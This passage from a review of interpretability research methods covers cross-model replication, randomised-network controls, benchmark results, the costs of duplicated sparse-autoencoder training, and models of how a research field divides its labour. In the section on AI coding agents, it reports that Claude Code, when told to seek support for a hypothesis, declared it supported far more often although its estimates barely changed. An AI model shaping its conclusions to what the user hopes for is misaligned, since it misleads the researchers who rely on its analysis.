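| Estimating the effect of patching with gradients, in several steps | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Isolating whole paths from input to output | 0.02 | 0.57 |
| Gradient estimates, dropping connections whose effect is unstable | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The four real methods are nearly tied on GPT-2 small, but two of them do only moderately better than chance on Qwen. A researcher who used exact patching alone might conclude that Qwen has no compact circuit for the task, although the gradient methods find one. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching may have done worse because it was so slow that they ran it on fewer examples. Exact patching also tests connections one at a time, which can miss how they act together. A group whose finding fails on a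 second model should therefore try another method on that model before deciding that the two models work differently.

### A randomised model

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis falsely detected brain activity related to the people's emotions, because the researchers had tested a huge number of small regions without correcting for how many would pass by chance. Interpretability has the same problem. Testing all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small at the usual 5% level would produce about seven false positives even if no head mattered.

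A correction for the number of tests removes those. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is more concerned with results that are large compared with chance but not compared with an untrained network. Its remedy is to run the whole analysis on the real model and on B copies with random weights, then calculate

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well as the real model) / (B + 1)

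With 20 random copies, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or 0.048, which is just below the usual threshold of 0.05. If even one copy matches the real model, p rises to 0.095.

Three experiments apply this to linear probes, with 100 randomised copies each:

- **Sentiment.** Probes on BERT predicted whether film reviews were positive. Every layer beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the randomised networks.
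- **Parts of speech.** Probes predicted whether a word was a noun, a verb and so on. Only BERT's middle layers did better than the randomised networks.
- **Places.** Probes on Pythia 160M predicted the latitude and longitude of named places. The random copies kept the real model's word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for each token at the start. Embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers improved on it slightly.

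The failures in the first two experiments undermine the claim that a layer of BERT computed the information, but they do not show that BERT lacks it. The word "excellent" signals a good review before any layer has processed it, and a random network preserves much of that signal. The places result is a success for the trained model, but a much smaller one than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

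Which random copy to use depends on the claim. Randomising all the weights tests whether training mattered, while keeping the trained embeddings and randomising the rest tests whether the later layers added anything. Shuffling the labels tests whether the probe is flexible enough to fit any labels.

A fully random model can be an awkward control for circuits. It does not favour Mary over John, so the share of its logit difference that a circuit recovers means little. Random circuits in the trained model, like those in the first row of Mueller and colleagues' results, are a useful extra check.

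### What common benchmarks settle

A benchmark fixes the tasks and the scoring, which removes much of the freedom that Miller and colleagues documented. MIB covers four tasks and four ordinary language models, and keeps a private test set. It shows that some circuit-finding methods clearly do better than others on its test. That test patches in values from altered inputs, which favors methods that search in the same way.

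MIB's other track tests whether a method can locate a particular variable, such as the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. Researchers swap that variable between two inputs and check whether the model's answer changes as expected. On one set of science questions, swapping features from Gemma Scope dictionaries worked 54% of the time in Gemma 2, averaged over layers, while swapping selected raw activation values worked 63% of the time. Distributed alignment search, which learns directions for the variable from examples, reached 76%.

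The last method had an advantage because researchers specified what it should look for. More flexible methods have since raised the scores further, and Arad and colleagues report large gains from nonlinear ones. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work showing that a flexible enough mapping can pass this kind of test even when the network does not use the proposed procedure. A higher score may therefore reflect a more powerful mapping rather than a better understanding of the model. The leaderboard would be more informative if it also showed each method's score on a randomised network.

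*SAEBench* (2025) collects tests for sparse autoencoders. Some measure how well an autoencoder reconstructs activations, or whether a single feature identifies a known concept. One has a language model write a label for each feature and checks whether the label predicts the feature's activity on new text. Others check whether editing features can remove knowledge, or change one fact about a city without changing the rest.

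These scores are a poor guide to whether the features would reappear. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B on different amounts of text. A dictionary trained on 5 million tokens came close to one trained on 500 million in reconstruction and in identifying concepts, but only 2% of its features strictly matched features in the other, compared with 29% for a dictionary trained on 50 million tokens. On several tests, the dictionaries trained on less text sometimes scored higher.

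In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) restricted how much parts of the autoencoder could learn. In some versions they froze the encoder or decoder at random values, and in another they let each decoder direction move only a limited distance from its random start. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for readable labels, against 0.90 for normal autoencoders, 0.69 against 0.72 for identifying concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts.

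This shows that the training the restricted versions skipped adds little to the test scores. It does not show that ordinary autoencoders learn nothing, because the restricted versions still trained one half freely, and a direction allowed to drift to a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting value can turn by about 37 degrees. Korznikov and colleagues also ran a separate experiment with artificial activations, where they knew the true features. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%.

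*AxBench* (2025) tests how well different methods steer a model towards mentioning a chosen concept. A language model rates each response 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single 0 makes the overall score 0. By this measure, sparse autoencoders did worse than simple alternatives, and plain prompting worked best.

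The result depended partly on labels. AxBench took its feature labels from Neuronpedia, so a feature could fail because its label was wrong. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) chose and labelled features using tags that people had put on Stack Exchange posts, and tuned the steering strength for each feature separately. On several topics, the features then scored about as well as AxBench had reported for LoRA, a form of further training that takes little compute, but prompting still did better.

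Part of the improvement came from choosing better features. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches for each topic, and those features steered better than randomly chosen ones even with their old Neuronpedia labels. A typical feature may therefore not steer well, even though some do. Jørgensen and Hansen also found cases where the rating model gave a text 0 for a concept that the text clearly included.

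AxBench's ranking of prompting above sparse autoencoders has therefore held up, but its estimate of how badly the autoencoders perform has not. Benchmarks can become another shared point of failure. A wrong Neuronpedia label affects both the people browsing features and the benchmark that evaluates those features. Two of NNsight's developers, Fiotto-Kaufman and Bau, also helped create MIB.

### Rival packages in brain imaging

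In a 2020 brain imaging study by Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues, 70 teams used different tools to analyse the same scans of 108 people making risky decisions. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* explains that each team answered nine yes-or-no questions about whether a particular brain region responded to some feature of the task. The answers varied from team to team.

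The study does not show how much of this was due to software, because the teams also made their own statistical choices. Bowring and colleagues had tested software more directly in 2019 by running data from three published studies through the three main packages, AFNI, FSL and SPM. The broad patterns of brain activity were similar, but the areas that counted as significant differed markedly. A small numerical difference can push a result across a threshold, and it could likewise change which heads are included in a circuit defined by a cutoff.

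Later work has tried to separate the causes. In *HCP Multi-Pipeline*, Germani, Fromont and colleagues (2025) ran 24 typical analyses on scans of 1,080 people and released all the results, including those for 1,000 groups of 50 people. Other researchers can now see how often a given choice changes a group's result. Different packages sometimes agree. *Successful reproduction of a large EEG study across software packages* reports that the findings of one study of the brain's electrical activity were reproduced in a different package.

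Interpretability researchers could run a better version of the 70-team study, because they can build a model whose mechanism they already know. MIB, by Mueller and colleagues, includes a model trained to pick names using a known circuit. The best method's rankings put a true connection above a false one 81% of the time, while rankings from exact patching did so only 28% of the time, which is worse than chance. If many groups studied such a model without being told its mechanism, the organisers could count how often the groups disagreed and how often they agreed on something false.

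## Counting the cost of fragmentation and duplicated work

A second library or dictionary can expose a mistake in the first, but building it takes work. Groups that work separately can run into four problems.

| Cost | What a group does again | What it uses up |
|---|---|---|
| Rediscovery | Finds a result, or a pitfall, that others have already published | Researchers' time |
| Rebuilding | Writes software that already exists | Programmers' time, including upkeep |
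| Retraining | Trains a dictionary for a model that already has one | Computing and storage |
| Translation | Converts data from one tool's format into another's | A little time for each pair of tools |

Nobody seems to have totalled these for the field. Retraining is the easiest to measure because papers often report their processor-hours. The evidence on the other three is mostly examples.

### Rediscovering known results

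Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace much of the rediscovery in interpretability to a split between two communities. The older community, in natural language processing, was publishing studies of what neural networks learn about grammar by 2016 and started the BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018.

The newer community began with image models. Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish his work from the usual method of the time, which highlighted the pixels that mattered most to a model's answer. His approach was new in research on image models. In 2021 this work moved to language models, where the older community was already pursuing similar goals with similar methods.

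The two groups had few chances to meet. Until mid-2023 the newcomers mostly shared their work on forums such as LessWrong, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some even argued against publishing, for fear of speeding up dangerous AI capabilities. When their papers did reach academic conferences, researchers from the older community complained that much of the work had precedents:

- **Probing.** Jacob Andreas joked in 2023 that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Language researchers had been training probes since about 2016.
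- **Activation patching.** Nanda's 2022 guide to the field credited the technique to a paper from that year. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that two other teams, led by Vig and by Geiger, had used it in 2020.
- **Distributional semantics,** the study of word meaning through the contexts in which words appear. Yoav Artzi said that one new finding reminded him of an example in a 2014 paper.

Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, complained that a 2023 paper on reading and controlling a model's representations had ignored about five years of relevant work, including better baselines.

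Missing an old warning can do more harm than missing an old method. By 2018, language researchers had found that some probes seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones. In 2025, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* was still demonstrating a similar problem. Anyone who learned probing without reading the older literature could have published several misleading results before discovering this.

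The reply to the critics is that the newcomers brought energy and resources. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who had both published in the older community, accept this and credit the newcomers with making interpretability popular. They also note that charities had given millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic work. Some of the newcomers' work was also new. For example, earlier studies had described individual attention heads, while Anthropic's researchers explained how pairs of heads work together to continue a repeated pattern. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, judge that the clash eventually led to a productive exchange.

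This is a good reason to welcome the newcomers, but it doesn't show that the rediscovery was necessary, since they could have brought the same energy and money and also read the older papers. The complaints also don't establish how much time was lost. Reinventing activation patching may have taken an afternoon, while the missing baselines may have wasted months.

### What it costs to train a dictionary

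Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) give the fullest account of a large release in *Gemma Scope*. They trained more than 400 sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, or over 2,000 counting versions with different numbers of active features. This took more than 20% of the computing used to train GPT-3. In the public announcement, also titled *Gemma Scope*, Google DeepMind (2024) puts the total at about 15% of the computing used to train Gemma 2 9B.

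The two percentages imply about the same amount of computation. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Gemma 2 9B has about 9 billion weights and was trained on 8 trillion tokens. Both percentages come to roughly 6 × 10²² operations, or about 35,000 hours on one Nvidia H100 running at half its peak speed.

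The team also saved about 20 pebibytes (22,500 terabytes) of activations. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically cost at most a tenth as much as regenerating them once. They could then train many dictionaries on the same activations, with one server feeding several training jobs at a time.

Google DeepMind's second release, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), covers every layer of five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion weights, in both base and chat versions. *Gemma Scope 2* reports about 110 petabytes of stored data, nearly five times as much as the first release, and over a trillion trained parameters. The parameter count is about 37 times the number of weights in the largest model covered.

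The second release includes many *transcoders*, which are similar to sparse autoencoders. A transcoder takes the input to a layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP) and approximates the MLP's output as a sum of a few features. The MLP is the part of the layer that processes each token position separately. A transcoder therefore describes a step of the computation, unlike an autoencoder, which describes the state at one point.

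A single group usually trains far less. Three 2026 studies reported their costs: *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* and *Teach the Way It Thinks*.

| Study | What it trained | Processor-hours |
|---|---|---|
| *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* | One transcoder for one layer | About 3 (H200) |
| *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* | Five transcoders on all layers of Gemma 3 4B | About 140 (H200) |
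| *Teach the Way It Thinks* | One autoencoder for one layer of Qwen3-1.7B | 116 (A100) |
| *Teach the Way It Thinks* | One autoencoder for one layer of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 352 (A100) |
| *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* | All of the study's transcoders, including debugging | About 800 (B200) |

The A100 is the slowest of these processors and the B200 the fastest, so the hours are only roughly comparable. Even within one study, one job took three times as many hours as a similar job on the same training text.

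Finding good settings can take longer than the final training. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, the runs and trials on one layer of Gemma 3 4B took about 300 hours, and trials of another design took 225 to 350 more. A group that publishes its settings, including those that failed, may therefore save others more time than if it published only the dictionary.

Publishing the dictionary still helps anyone who wants to check the study. For example, someone with the trained transcoders from *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* can repeat the other experiments on one workstation processor.

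### When sharing becomes cheaper

Suppose a shared release costs S to build and maintain. A group that works alone spends c, and a group that uses the release spends a on adapting it to its needs. For N groups, sharing is cheaper when

S + Na < Nc, or N > S / (c − a)

With invented costs of S = 600, c = 100 and a = 20, the threshold is 600 / 80 = 7.5, so sharing costs less when there are eight or more groups. Seven groups would spend 700 working alone and 740 sharing, while eight would spend 800 working alone and 760 sharing.

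The cost of adapting matters a great deal. If poor documentation raises a from 20 to 60, the threshold doubles to 15. If adapting the release costs as much as starting afresh, sharing never pays. Some groups may also try the release, find it unsuitable and train their own anyway. If a fraction q of them do so, the threshold becomes

N > S / ((1 − q)c − a)

With q at 30%, this is 600 / 50 = 12, so at least thirteen groups would have to use the release for it to save more resources than it took to produce.

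The published figures allow a crude estimate of how many groups would have to use Gemma Scope for it to save computing overall. The 800 B200-hours in the table equal roughly 1,800 H100-hours. If each group would otherwise have spent that much, and adapting the release took almost no computing, about twenty groups would offset the 35,000 hours used to make it. If each group needed only one three-hour transcoder, it would take nearly 12,000 groups. A complete set of dictionaries therefore saves computing mainly if many groups need many layers. These figures come from different models and leave out salaries, which may well be the larger cost for a small job.

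The rule also counts only money that groups would otherwise have spent. A student who couldn't have afforded a dictionary saves no money by using Gemma Scope, but can now do the study. Lieberum and colleagues gave this wider access as a main reason for the release, since the expense had limited such research outside industry.

### Circuit tracing and its joint replication

In 2025 several organisations built versions of a method from Anthropic, then jointly published a comparison of those versions. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) train a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones. They replace the model's MLPs with it to get a *replacement model*, built from features that people can try to label.

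They then run a prompt and draw an *attribution graph*, which shows active features as points and their effects on one another as arrows. For a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph can show the intermediate steps that lead to "Austin". *Error nodes* represent whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce, which the graph leaves unexplained.

Anthropic had used the method on its own closed model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public version on May 29 that works on open-weight models. A joint report followed in August, which Lin (2025), in *Interpretability Orgs, Assemble!*, lists as *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*. Its opening section is by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath. The organisations had contributed different parts:

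| Organisation | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | The original method, and the circuit-tracer library, written by two of its research fellows |
| Decode Research | The viewer on Neuronpedia, where anyone can make a graph |
| Google DeepMind | The Gemma Scope transcoders that circuit-tracer first used for Gemma 2 2B |
| EleutherAI | Attribute, a separate library for making graphs, and code for training cross-layer transcoders |
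| Goodfire | An internal version of the method, which it tried on GPT-2 |

The first Gemma graphs reused Google's transcoders, so nobody had to train new ones. The library is also easy to adopt, since people can use it on Neuronpedia without installing anything or run it on free Google machines, according to the *circuit-tracer* package page. Neuronpedia's users had made over 7,000 graphs by the time of the joint report.

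The new versions reproduced many of Anthropic's findings, though the graphs had gaps and some features nobody could interpret. The mechanisms were often less interesting than those in Haiku, because the models were small. Cross-layer transcoders beat single-layer ones on GPT-2 and on a Llama model with about a billion weights, even when both had the same number of parameters. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) also found that cross-layer transcoders gave sparser graphs for Gemma 3 1B.

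The results for skip connections were mixed. A skip connection gives a transcoder a linear route from input to output, so its features only have to account for the rest. On GPT-2, Lindsey and colleagues found that skip connections reduced the approximation error but usually made the graphs worse as measured by replacement score, which is the share of influence on the output that comes from the input tokens instead of from error nodes. They suspect that the linear route carries errors forward from earlier layers. On Llama, skip connections helped somewhat, but less than cross-layer transcoders did.

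McDougall and colleagues found that skip connections improved both the approximation and the graphs. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* calls them "strictly beneficial" and recommends using them. But McDougall and colleagues tested a different model and scored graphs by how few features account for most of the influence on the output, showing results for one prompt. Computing both scores on both models would help settle the question.

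Earlier researchers had found evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them using something like trigonometry. Attribution graphs instead showed features for particular combinations of numbers, as in a lookup table. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that transcoders explain the difference, because their training rewards preserving information but not its geometric arrangement. If so, five organisations using transcoders could all have found the lookup table and missed the helix.

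Separate libraries took extra programming time, but the collaborators recovered some of it by sharing what they had learned. They timed different ways of multiplying the mostly empty arrays that transcoders produce, and found that the same calculation took 8.35 seconds in one PyTorch storage format and 0.87 seconds in another. They also reported that they had tried further training to match GPT-2's predictions, but dropped it because it improved the match while lowering the replacement score from 0.723 to 0.705.

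Saving activations for a billion tokens from every layer of the small Llama model takes over 130 terabytes of storage, which most university groups can't spare. EleutherAI's training code avoids this by computing activations as it needs them. This prevents it from shuffling them in the usual way, but the collaborators found that this made little difference to the final result.

### Translating between formats

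Each pair of tools that exchange data needs a converter in each direction. Five tools would need 5 × 4 = 20 converters, or ten if each tool converts only to and from a common format. Neuronpedia published a format for attribution graphs, adapted from Anthropic's, and a checker that detects errors and missing fields. Goodfire and EleutherAI have uploaded graphs to the shared viewer. nnterp uses the same names for corresponding parts of different models, which saves similar work when researchers move between models.

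One addition to a shared library can also save many users from repeating the same work. In 2026, Neuronpedia reported that circuit-tracer now supported transcoders from a team at Meta, so people who want to make graphs with those transcoders no longer have to write a converter.

Researchers who share dictionaries need to agree on what the numbers mean as well as on a file format. Lieberum and colleagues rescaled activations during training, then adjusted the finished dictionaries to accept unscaled activations. Without that adjustment, every user would have needed to know the right scale. They also left the start-of-text marker out of their training data, as did He, Shu and colleagues (2024) in *Llama Scope*. A researcher who applies one of these dictionaries to that marker will still get a list of active features, but the dictionary was never trained to describe it.

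### Telling waste from useful replication

In 2024, He et al. released Llama Scope, a set of 256 dictionaries for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, partly to reduce redundant training. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) then trained a new transcoder for every layer of the chat version. Dictionaries trained on one version sometimes work on the other, so a quick test of the old ones would have been worthwhile, but training new ones was not obviously a waste.

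Other overlaps have similar explanations. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, has two dictionaries for every layer of seven Qwen models, 544 in total. One of the seven is the base version of Qwen3-1.7B, the model for which *Teach the Way It Thinks* trained its own autoencoder. Both papers appeared in May 2026, so neither team could easily have used the other's work. The autoencoder in *Teach the Way It Thinks* also had four times as many features as the *Qwen-Scope* dictionaries for activations of the same size.

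*REINS-SAE*, a release for a 2026 conference paper, includes dictionaries for two Qwen3.5 base models, one with 2 billion weights and one with 4 billion. Qwen-Scope also covers the smaller model but not the larger one. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* had to train new transcoders for Gemma 3 4B because it studied the training itself.

Some duplicates require few extra resources. *A Bunch of Matryoshka SAEs* describes dictionaries that researchers trained with computing left over at the end of MATS, a research training programme. Two of their three models already had Gemma Scope dictionaries, but the new dictionaries used the Matryoshka design, which trains smaller dictionaries nested inside a larger one. Google's second release also uses a version of this design.

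A second dictionary is most useful when someone compares it with the first, as Paulo and Belrose did. If two groups train the same design without comparing or publishing their dictionaries, they do all the work of replication but learn nothing about stability. Outsiders can't count such cases because the dictionaries are unpublished.

The maker of a large release can make the comparison easy by including versions trained from different seeds. Unlike the first Gemma Scope, the second does this for part of the release, so users can check whether a feature reappears without retraining anything.

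Deliberate rediscovery can be useful too, because a known answer can be used to test a tool. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tests the new method on a mechanism that researchers already understood. But a researcher who is unaware of the earlier result may announce it as a discovery.

### AI agents and the price of another tool

AI coding agents make it cheaper to write a new library, but this doesn't automatically favour separate tools. If agents halve S, c and a, the break-even point stays at eight groups. If they reduce only the cost of working alone, from 100 to 40, the break-even point rises to 600 / 20 = 30 groups, and many shared tools would no longer save money. If agents mainly help people adapt existing tools, the break-even point falls.

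If shared tools keep their advantage, upkeep is the most likely reason, since agents have done less to reduce it. Agents also can't remove most of the cost of retraining. They may shorten the debugging, but the final training run needs about the same number of processor-hours whether a person or an agent wrote the code.

Cheap agents could create another kind of concentration if they all choose the same methods. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking agents whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 human teams had already answered using the same data. It compared 20 runs each of Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex with 20 of the human teams.

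Codex's methods were about as diverse as the human teams'. Claude Code tried 53 versions of the analysis per run, compared with 18 for Codex and an average of 16 for the human teams. Both agents' estimates were mostly close to the human ones, but there were some signs of narrowing. Codex used ordinary linear regression in 95% of its runs and never used logistic regression, a common alternative for yes-or-no outcomes. Both agents also seem to have built their overall measure of support from a more uniform set of survey questions than the human teams did.

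When Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis, the share of runs in which it concluded that the hypothesis was supported rose from 10% to 90%, although its estimates barely changed. A group that uses agents should therefore set its rule for drawing a conclusion before the agent starts.

This evidence is encouraging, but it covers only two agents on one social science problem, and interpretability may turn out differently. The agents in that study could install any software. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave theirs four tools, all built on TransformerLens: activation patching, attention patterns, a list of token positions, and a way to read intermediate activations as predicted words. An agent with these tools can design many experiments, but none that use a different library or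 a sparse autoencoder. The people who choose agents' tools could narrow the field's methods even if the agents make varied choices.

Haklay and colleagues tested whether an agent could explain circuits that researchers had already described. They used six cases, including the name-picking task in GPT-2 small. For each case, the agent received the list of components and worked out what each one did, making about 14 tool calls per component. A second model then compared its explanations with the published ones.

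The agent seemed competitive with the human researchers, but a simpler system that received one fixed batch of results and chose no experiments did about as well. Some of the published answers were also doubtful. Researchers had described one attention head in Pythia 160M as attending to the previous token, but in a test on 150 texts, the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time. An agent that correctly rejected the published label would get a lower score.

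The agent's model, Claude Opus 4.1, also showed signs of having memorised at least one of the published results, and it could guess others from superficial clues. If an agent "replicates" a famous circuit from memory, its agreement with the published result adds no confidence in that result. As a partial remedy, Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no published answer. It checks whether components that the agent describes as doing the same job can be swapped for one another in the model.

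Outside such tests, the same memory could reduce rediscovery. A newcomer about to write up activation patching as a new idea could learn from a model trained on both communities' papers that researchers were already using it in 2020. Researchers have not yet measured how often agents provide this kind of correction.

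## Deciding how many competing toolchains to support

A funder can use the break-even rule to work out when sharing a tool costs less than duplicating it, but the rule leaves out what the field might gain from a second tool that works differently. Philosophers of science have studied that gain since 1990, mostly with small mathematical models.

### Kitcher's model

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined a community of chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can photograph it with X-rays or guess and build models. Everyone agrees that X-rays are more likely to work, so every chemist sensibly uses them. If X-rays fail, the community has nothing to fall back on, although no individual made a mistake.

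Kitcher gave each method a chance of success that rises with the number of people using it, quickly at first and then more slowly:

chance of success = p(1 − e^(−kn))

Here n is the number of people, p is the method's chance of success with unlimited effort, and k determines how quickly adding people raises the chance of success toward p. Suppose each of ten research groups can use either toolchain A, which succeeds with chance 0.6(1 − 0.5ⁿ), or toolchain B, which succeeds with chance 0.4(1 − 0.5ⁿ). If a toolchain succeeds, its users share one unit of credit equally. The table assumes that the two toolchains succeed or fail independently.

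| Groups on A and B | Chance that at least one succeeds | Expected credit per group on A | Expected credit per group on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 0.60 | 0.060 | – |
| 9 and 1 | 0.68 | 0.067 | 0.200 |
| 8 and 2 | 0.72 | 0.075 | 0.150 |
| 7 and 3 | 0.74 | 0.085 | 0.117 |
| 6 and 4 | 0.74 | 0.098 | 0.094 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.74 | 0.116 | 0.078 |

The best split is six and four, by a small margin. Moving the first group to B produces more than half of the total improvement, because the tenth group on A was adding almost nothing.

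Self-interest is enough to produce this split. When all ten groups use A, each expects 0.060 in credit, and the first group to move to B would expect 0.200. Groups keep moving until six are on A and four are on B. After that, a group that moved from B to A would see its expected credit fall from 0.094 to 0.085, and a group that moved from A to B would see its credit fall from 0.098 to 0.078. Kitcher concluded that a wish for fame can serve science better than a pure wish to use the best method.

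This fails if B takes too much work to build. The first group gains 0.14 by moving, so nobody starts if building B would reduce that group's expected credit by more than 0.14. The limit may be much lower, because once three other groups have joined, the founder's credit falls to 0.094, only 0.034 more than it had at the beginning. A group that foresees this will prefer to wait for someone else to build B, and so will the other nine. A funder can solve the problem by paying for B to be built.

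The gain also depends on the two toolchains succeeding independently. Kitcher assumed that the two methods could never both succeed, to keep the algebra simple, and this makes a second method look even more valuable. Toolchains that share code or assumptions are more likely to succeed or fail together. If their successes have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that at least one succeeds under the six–four split drops from 0.74 to 0.63, hardly better than putting everyone on A.

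A third toolchain adds less than the second. If its chance of success with unlimited effort is 0.2, the best split is five, three and two groups, and the chance of at least one success rises from 0.74 to 0.77. If it is as good as B, the chance rises to 0.82.

### When one group is not enough

Some methods achieve little until several groups work on them. A new library needs documentation, bug reports and example studies before it is much use to anyone. Kitcher covered this case with a second formula, in which progress starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. If a toolchain needs five groups to reach its full potential, the formula for up to five groups is

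chance of success = p(3n² − 2n³/5)/25

A single group that moves to B now has only a 0.042 chance of success, so it would lose by leaving A, where it expects 0.060. Two groups that move together have a 0.141 chance, or 0.070 each, so both gain. Other groups then gain by following, and the community again ends up with six groups on A and four on B.

Kitcher's remedy was for the head of a laboratory to move a whole team at once. A funder can do the same by giving linked grants to two or three groups that agree to use the new toolchain. If it instead pays one group to build the toolchain and hopes that others will adopt it, the toolchain could go unused.

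### When popularity attracts more users

In the model, each extra user of A makes A less attractive, because more people share the credit. With software, extra users often make a tool more attractive, because a popular library has more tutorials, more people who can answer questions and more reviewers who understand the results.

De Langhe and Greiff (2010), in *Standards and the distribution of cognitive labour*, built a model with this feature, comparing scientific standards to computer operating systems. Each scientist gives every standard a score:

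score = own preference + c × the standard's share of recent work

The scientist then contributes to the standard with the highest score. Preferences run from 0 to 1, and c measures how much popularity matters. Suppose a scientist rates A at 0.5 and B at 0.8. If A accounts for 60% of recent work and B for 40%, the scientist stays with B unless c is above 1.5. If A accounts for 90%, the scientist switches to A when c is above 0.375.

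De Langhe and Greiff simulated up to 1,000 scientists choosing among five standards. When c was 1 or more, all the scientists eventually adopted the same standard and never left it. Small early differences determined which standard they adopted. When c was lower and new scientists replaced old ones, a standard could dominate for a while and then decline.

They accept that scientists who use the same standard may still compete for credit as Kitcher described. But those scientists also share an interest in recruiting more users, since a result matters more when more people care about the problem. Letting groups choose for themselves may therefore produce one dominant toolchain instead of a useful split among several.

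They recommend making it easier to move between standards, for instance by teaching students more than one. The simulation treats standards as completely incompatible, but interpretability tools are partly compatible. Common names for model parts, such as those in nnterp, and Neuronpedia's shared graph format already let people move some of their work between tools. Funding converters and courses that teach two libraries would probably cost less than funding a new library, and would make any later competitor easier to adopt.

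### Can a field share its results too quickly?

A shared toolchain also makes results easier to share, because everyone can rerun the same notebook. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) found that sharing results widely can sometimes be harmful.

His model can describe a group of doctors choosing between two drugs. Everyone knows that the old drug works half the time. The new one works 50.1% of the time, but the doctors know only that the rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%. Each doctor starts with a random degree of belief that the new drug is better, and in each round gives 1,000 patients whichever drug looks better to them. The doctors then update their beliefs using their own results and those of the colleagues they're in touch with.

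Bad luck can lead a group to abandon the better drug. A doctor who is 53% confident in the new drug might see it work for 480 patients out of 1,000 instead of the expected 501. By Bayes' rule, the doctor's confidence falls to 49%, so they go back to the old drug. If everyone sees the same unlucky results, everyone may go back, and nobody collects more data on the new drug. If the doctors form a ring and each hears only from two neighbours, someone is more likely to keep trying it. Zollman found that fully connected groups agreed sooner but settled on the worse drug more often.

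In 2010 he got the same result with doctors who could consider any success rate, not just two. He also found that stubborn doctors could preserve diversity even when communication was not limited. He concluded that a community needs diversity that lasts long enough to test the options and then ends.

Research on stomach ulcers went wrong in a similar way. In 1954 a prominent specialist, Palmer, examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living in the stomach. Most researchers then dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers, and few took it up again until the late 1970s. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall won a Nobel Prize in 2005 for showing that it was right. Palmer had used a stain that shows the responsible bacterium poorly, although a better one existed. Slower communication might have kept more people working on the bacterial theory, but a second team using a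 different stain could have found the mistake directly.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran Zollman's model with a much wider range of settings, at least 10,000 times for each. With ten doctors who each saw 1,000 patients per round, the ring's advantage was under two percentage points when the new drug worked 51% of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5%. Larger groups also benefited less. With 100 doctors and the original success rates, the fully connected group chose correctly 99.12% of the time and the ring 100%, but the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds to agree, compared with 20 for the fully connected group.

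Limiting communication therefore helps only when the options are nearly equal, the community is small and each batch of data is small. Even then, Rosenstock and colleagues point out, a community can do better by requiring more evidence before it drops an option, or by keeping some people working on the option that looks worse. Both approaches let everyone use all the data.

Interpretability is a fairly small field, and some of its methods score almost the same on common tasks. But an interpretability group can run two methods on the same saved activations in one afternoon, whereas a doctor in the model learns about a drug only by prescribing it. The field also kept releasing sparse autoencoders after Google DeepMind's discouraging report on them. A funder has little reason to slow the spread of results, but good reason to keep a few groups working on a method that has just become unpopular.

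### A simulation of uniform advice

In *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (August 2026), Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin simulated what happens when researchers all take advice from the same AI system. A monoculture here is a community whose members all work in much the same way.

Each of the 100 simulated researchers has a research strategy of 20 yes-or-no choices. The value of each choice depends on nine of the others, so a change that helps one researcher may hurt another. The AI can advise only on the half of the choices that are computational. In the main version, each researcher can change ten of the choices without help.

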